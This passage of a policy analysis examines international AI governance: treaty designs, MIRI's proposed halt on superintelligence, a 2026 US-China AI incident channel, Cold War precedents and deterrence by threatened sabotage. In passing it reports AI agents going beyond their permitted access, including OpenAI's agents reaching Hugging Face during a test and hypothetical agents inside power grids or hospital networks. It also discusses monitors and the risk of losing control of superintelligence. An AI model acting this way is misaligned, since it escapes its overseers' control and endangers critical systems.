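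Under this design, no international body would own a guardian system. A guardian trained above the threshold would have to pass the same tests as any other model, and Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption that some proposals give to a joint international laboratory. One such proposal would reserve all models trained with more than 10²³ operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. That exemption would have left the most powerful system with less outside scrutiny than any other.

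The tests are the weak point, because evaluators do not yet know how to design reliable and comprehensive ones. UK AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues therefore want developers to present additional evidence of safety, and accredited private firms to audit developers' security and management. They also accept that the public and politicians may support a treaty only after AI has done visible harm, so they recommend that companies start reporting incidents now. These measures only partly solve the problem. If several imperfect tests miss the same flaw, a dangerous guardian could pass all of them. A state could also reject a foreign institute's verdict, and the treaty leaves enforcement to that state.

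#### Halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the race instead of managing it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think building it with current methods would probably end in catastrophe, and they argue that nobody in a joint international project would know how to make it safe either.

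Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵. Anyone who owned more than 16 advanced chips, together worth roughly $500,000, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a technical body would carry out the daily work, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

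Existing models could continue to run, so a guardian could use one of them. Improving it would be difficult because an ordinary successor to today's best models would be illegal, though the technical body could authorise some specialised training for safety purposes. Attackers would face the same limit if the checks worked, but they could still discover new ways of using old models, and the guardian's developers would have fewer ways to respond.

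The council's rule of consensus restores the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Unless the rule made an exception, China or the United States could block an inspection of its own facilities. To address this danger, the draft relies mainly on the two rivals to watch each other. Each would keep its own intelligence operations, and states with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on it. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. This arrangement is probably more realistic than expecting a technical body to punish a superpower, but a false alarm could start a war. A guardian that supplied the evidence would therefore need to be much more reliable than one that only blocked network traffic.

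Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some added risk of authoritarian rule. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. It suggests starting with domestic tracking of chips, a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and secure communication between officials. This is a good reason to prepare a text in advance, but it gives little indication of whether governments would choose this text in a crisis.

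#### Three layers

Stauffacher asks much less of states. Only his top layer, which covers extreme risks, would be binding. Below it would be voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents. Each country would still decide everything else, including how it buys and uses AI.

Most AI security systems would fall into the lower two layers. Governments would negotiate over lent models and stationed monitors much as they do now. Only a guardian that enforced the binding core would need international authority. The poorest countries would gain most from the access that Stauffacher wants to include in the bargain. He suggests helping countries adapt open models to their own needs, sharing regional computing centres, and funding fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus as public goods.

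Stauffacher's threshold works only if authorities can find the computers that run advanced AI. He acknowledges that capable models are moving onto smaller devices and that armed forces increasingly use commercial data centres, which makes oversight harder. He responds that states should act soon, while development is still concentrated. The regular reviews he proposes would keep the threshold up to date, but they would not help a guardian find a model already copied to thousands of private machines.

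### A small club or every country

Intelsat took only two years to go from an American law to an international agreement. The United States avoided the UN because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks and that developing countries would demand one vote each. It negotiated first with a few allies, and the Europeans shortened the process further by bargaining as a group. By contrast, WHO members are still negotiating the pandemic annex, even though it doesn't involve a system that could shut down a country's computers, as an AI security system could.

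A small club gives outsiders no say in rules that may affect them. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. These countries may reasonably object if a club's guardian monitors their networks or blocks their traffic. Their objection is weaker if the guardian protects only the members' own networks, since outsiders then miss only the chance to share that protection. A club is therefore a better starting point for shared defence than for enforcing rules on everyone.

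Clubs that start with a few states can grow. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American and Soviet cooperation led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has about 190 members. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, started with the G7 and now has 40 members. Intelsat's permanent treaty took effect with more than 60 states, and China joined in 1977. But these are successes, and nobody has counted the clubs that stayed small.

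Whether outsiders join depends on what they lose by staying out. Suppose each existing member adds b to the value of joining, through trade, shared warnings and access to the system. Staying outside is worth a, because the outsider can develop AI without restrictions. Each member's restraint adds another c to that value, since the outsider then has one competitor fewer. With n members, an outsider will join if

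bn > a + cn

If b is 0.3, c is 0.1 and a is 2, the club needs more than ten members before the next state wants to join. The founders must offer the first ten some other incentive. If c is as large as b, the club won't be attractive at any size.

Intelsat's c was close to zero, because a country gained little when other countries shared satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival network in 1971, but it remained small and did Intelsat little harm. A halt to advanced AI would have a much larger c, since one country that carried on could overtake all the others. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly every other country.

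Founders can raise b by reserving benefits for members. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. Under one proposal they review, an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Withholding warnings about software flaws from non-members would be a poor incentive, because attackers could use unpatched computers in those countries to attack members.

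A club could also promise to widen its membership and share power later, as Intelsat's founders did. The United States wanted the interim agreements to last as long as possible, so the date for new talks mattered. Countries that join an AI body on unequal terms could also ask for the founders' extra votes to expire after, for example, five years unless a wider agreement replaced them, so that the founders would lose by delaying. Latecomers would then have an incentive to delay, so the interim rules would also need to establish who would run the system after the votes expired.

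## What the United States and China have agreed

Most designs for a binding AI agreement depend on the United States and China, but the two countries have so far agreed to much less. They plan to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Neither has publicly accepted a foreign AI security system, a foreign inspector or a limit on its own models.

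### The September texts

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would hold formal talks on governing AI, as South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Officials had held such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, without producing a joint document. When President Xi came to Washington in late September, the two sides gave the dialogue a name, set a date for the next round and added the channel.

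Each government published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the eight-point consensus that China's foreign ministry announced.

| Matter | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
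| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The substance is nearly identical. The disagreement over terminology matters little as long as everyone knows that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Researchers use the term more strictly, and an "SI incident" in their sense could not yet happen.

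The leaders' statements around the summit differed more. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

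The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They might need both military communications and the AI safety channel during an AI incident. If a company's AI agent broke into a power grid, civilian officials might hear of it first, while the other country's armed forces were already treating it as an attack.

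### The Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel in meetings before the September summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

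Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, but announced no breakthrough. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day.

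Bessent's two sentences set different limits. An AI monitor that cuts off an intruder on a military network without asking anybody would break the understanding if humans must take part in every military decision, but probably not if the rule covers only major actions. "Involved" is also vague enough to describe either an officer who approves each strike or one who switched the system on that morning.

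VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. The Chinese wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) commits the two countries to working together to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments included this in their written accounts.

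Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for a Trump-Xi meeting. The known topics for Miami are tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. By early December, neither government had announced a plan to settle the details of the AI channel there.

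### What the public texts leave out

Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would qualify or what notice each side would give. According to The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. A broad definition could flood the channel with reports of ordinary hacking, while a narrow one might lead a government to treat an AI agent inside a Chinese hospital's computers as a matter for the company.

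Wu also asked who would staff each end. Bessent's department handles finance and sanctions and does not run a cyber operations centre. A duty officer who can't read a server log will have to pass the alert to someone who can. If nobody has agreed in advance who that is, the attack could be over before the alert reaches them.

The public texts also do not specify what must happen after an alert. They state no duty for the sender to stop its agents, preserve their records or answer questions by a deadline, or for the recipient to hold back while it checks. Neither country gets a right to place a monitor or an inspector in the other. The channel is only for reporting threats, not for finding them or acting against them, and each government decides what to report.

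A gap in domestic law may matter more than any of these, because a government can warn the other only about what it knows. If an American company took as long to tell the US government about an agent in a Chinese network as OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, the warning would reach China weeks late, even if the channel between the governments were perfectly staffed. Both countries would therefore need to require developers to report such events quickly.

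### Why rivals begin with warnings

A warning exposes very little because the sender chooses what to reveal and no foreigner enters its buildings. Either side can leave without losing a service it depends on. In the earlier bargaining model, the losses from exposure and from a cut-off are therefore both close to zero. The two sides also share an interest in avoiding a war that starts by mistake.

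A government planning a real attack would send the same reassurance as an innocent one. An AI alert would therefore be more convincing if it included facts the recipient could check against its own records, such as the addresses the agents used and when they connected.

#### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. On 20 June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It was a teletype circuit, because written messages leave less room for mistranslation than a telephone call. The memorandum required each government to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment.

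The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for an intervention.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was much less useful when the two sides' interests conflicted. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called the answer false.

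The United States and China have had a military telephone link since 2008, but it works only when both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined.

#### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely in the 1960s, and some collided. On 25 May 1972, the two countries signed an agreement on how their captains should behave. It barred ships and aircraft from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required vessels watching a formation to stay far enough away to avoid collisions, and both navies to use agreed signals. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping, and officers met every year to review incidents.

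The agreement did not limit how many ships either country built or where on the high seas it sent them. Senior American naval officials reported in the 1980s that dangerous incidents had become much rarer. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the decline, but the annual meetings continued when relations worsened after the invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement did not settle rights in coastal waters, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

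The equivalent for AI would be rules, agreed before anything goes wrong, on what agents may do. The two governments could list systems that no agent may probe, such as hospitals and nuclear command networks, and give notice of large cyber tests. If another government had noticed strange traffic during OpenAI's July test, advance notice would have given it an explanation to check first, though it would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

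#### The 1987 risk reduction centres

On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear risk reduction centres that made warnings between them routine. Each country opened a centre in its own capital, staffed it with its own people and connected it to the other by satellite. Some early proposals would have put American and Soviet officers in the same room, but American officials worried about what the Soviet staff might learn there.

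At first the centres mainly carried notices of missile launches, but later arms treaties greatly increased their traffic. Under New START alone, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Daily traffic kept the equipment working and the staff in practice for a crisis. But most of that traffic depended on treaties. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required, though it kept announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

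None of the three arrangements changed either country's arsenal, but all of them specified much more than the AI channel does publicly. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents offers a possible model for the missing definition. It required each side to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a nuclear war, and it required the weapon's owner to make every effort to render it harmless. An AI version could require a government to report any unauthorised agent that reached listed infrastructure, and to make the developer shut it down.

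### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil took more than a decade to move from rivalry to mutual inspection. In the 1970s, each had a military government and a nuclear programme that could have led to a bomb, and each had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its president told Brazil's president.

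Civilian presidents took over in both countries during the next two years. They set up a joint working group on nuclear policy in 1985. President Sarney of Brazil toured Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and President Alfonsín of Argentina visited the Brazilian navy's nuclear centre in 1988. Each leader saw a site that his own generals had worried about, although the visits were not inspections.

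In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons and creating a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country appoints two of the agency's four commissioners, and inspectors from each country check the other's sites. That December the two countries signed an agreement with the IAEA, which makes its own inspections, so other countries don't have to rely on Brazil's and Argentina's assurances. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

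Several conditions that helped those two countries are absent between the United States and China. Neither of those two had a bomb or feared that an inspector would learn how to destroy its defences, so, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, opening up did little to reduce their security. Both also faced restrictions on nuclear imports, and mutual inspection let them reassure suppliers while still refusing a treaty they considered unfair. No stronger power could reward the United States and China in the same way.

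Nuclear material was also easier to inspect than AI models are. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with the records, but someone could copy an AI model without recording the copy. The Argentine and Brazilian governments controlled their nuclear programmes, whereas private companies own the leading American models.

Even under this friendly arrangement, Brazil put screens around its enrichment centrifuges in 2004 to protect their design and would not let IAEA inspectors see them in full. The inspectors settled for checking the pipes and other visible parts. Brazil did this thirteen years after creating ABACC, so an American or Chinese company will probably object at least as strongly to showing its newest model to the other country's officials.

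The years before 1991 are therefore a more useful precedent than the agency itself. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods resembles the early technical contacts, since each side could learn how the other works without seeing any particular model. The equivalent next step would be a visit to a testing centre, well before anyone proposed a joint monitor.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

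Rivals that cannot inspect each other might rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead with superintelligent AI. They would act whether they feared the project would succeed or its developers would lose control of the AI, because either outcome would endanger them.

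The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run to open attacks on power supplies, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would not start the race. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep deterrence stable, they suggest that governments make clear what would trigger an attack, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

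Their proposal avoids the hardest part of an agreement, since no state needs to consent to an inspector or trust a shared authority. It also gives each state a reason to be somewhat open, because a rival that can see a project is harmless has less reason to attack it.

Critics object mainly that a state may not know when to strike. AI improves through thousands of small changes that outsiders can rarely observe, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. A state may act too late to stop its rival, or so early that it starts a conflict over an ordinary training run. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has worked before without precise red lines.

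False alarms make the objection more serious, as some invented figures show. Suppose a rival is pursuing a forbidden project in 5% of years. Intelligence agencies detect such a project 90% of the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

About two alarms in three would be false, even with good intelligence. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but if it never attacked, its threats would not be credible. An incident channel would help a little by letting a worried government question its rival before attacking, but the rival would have a strong incentive to call a dangerous project harmless.

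AI security systems could weaken this kind of deterrence. A good monitor makes covert cyberattacks on a data centre less likely to succeed. These attacks are a rival's mildest and most deniable threat, and without them it would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. The same monitor also stops criminals and runaway AI agents, so few governments would give it up to stay vulnerable to a rival.

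Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November, three days after the Shenzhen meeting, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are, VOA reports. Deterrence between states does not reduce that danger once a model exists.

### The November chip restrictions

On 15 November, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to American computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them in other countries. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

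Suppliers of advanced chips must now obtain a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure for chips. That is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later changes who uses them.

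The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the department had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The rule therefore relies on a broad view of what counts as an export, much as the order against Fable and Mythos did. The rule also formally repealed the Biden-era rule on AI exports, which the department had already stopped enforcing.

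The United States and China can cooperate despite their rivalry. China received Trump warmly and promised more cooperation on AI, although its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc before, during and after the agreements of 1963, 1972 and 1987. A country can restrict exports to a rival and still share warnings with it, because a warning does not make the rival stronger.

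It is also unclear what the rule shows about American intentions. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of a split within the government. Allegations of chip smuggling to China had also put Nvidia under scrutiny, and Congress was likely to investigate, so Washington might have issued the rule that week regardless of its view of the AI talks.

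The restrictions are stronger evidence against an agreement on anything more intrusive than a warning. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, also leads on the AI channel. He told CNBC that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best American defence was for its own laboratories to stay ahead. A government that holds this view is unlikely to share its best security system with China or let a Chinese one into its networks. Beijing also has reason to refuse. Its regulators had already alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip contained back doors, and according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best chip they are allowed to buy.

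The rule may affect countries outside the rivalry sooner. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government fears that the chips will end up in China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. An Indonesian ministry that wanted to run a foreign monitor on its own new servers might therefore need American permission for both the chips and the model.
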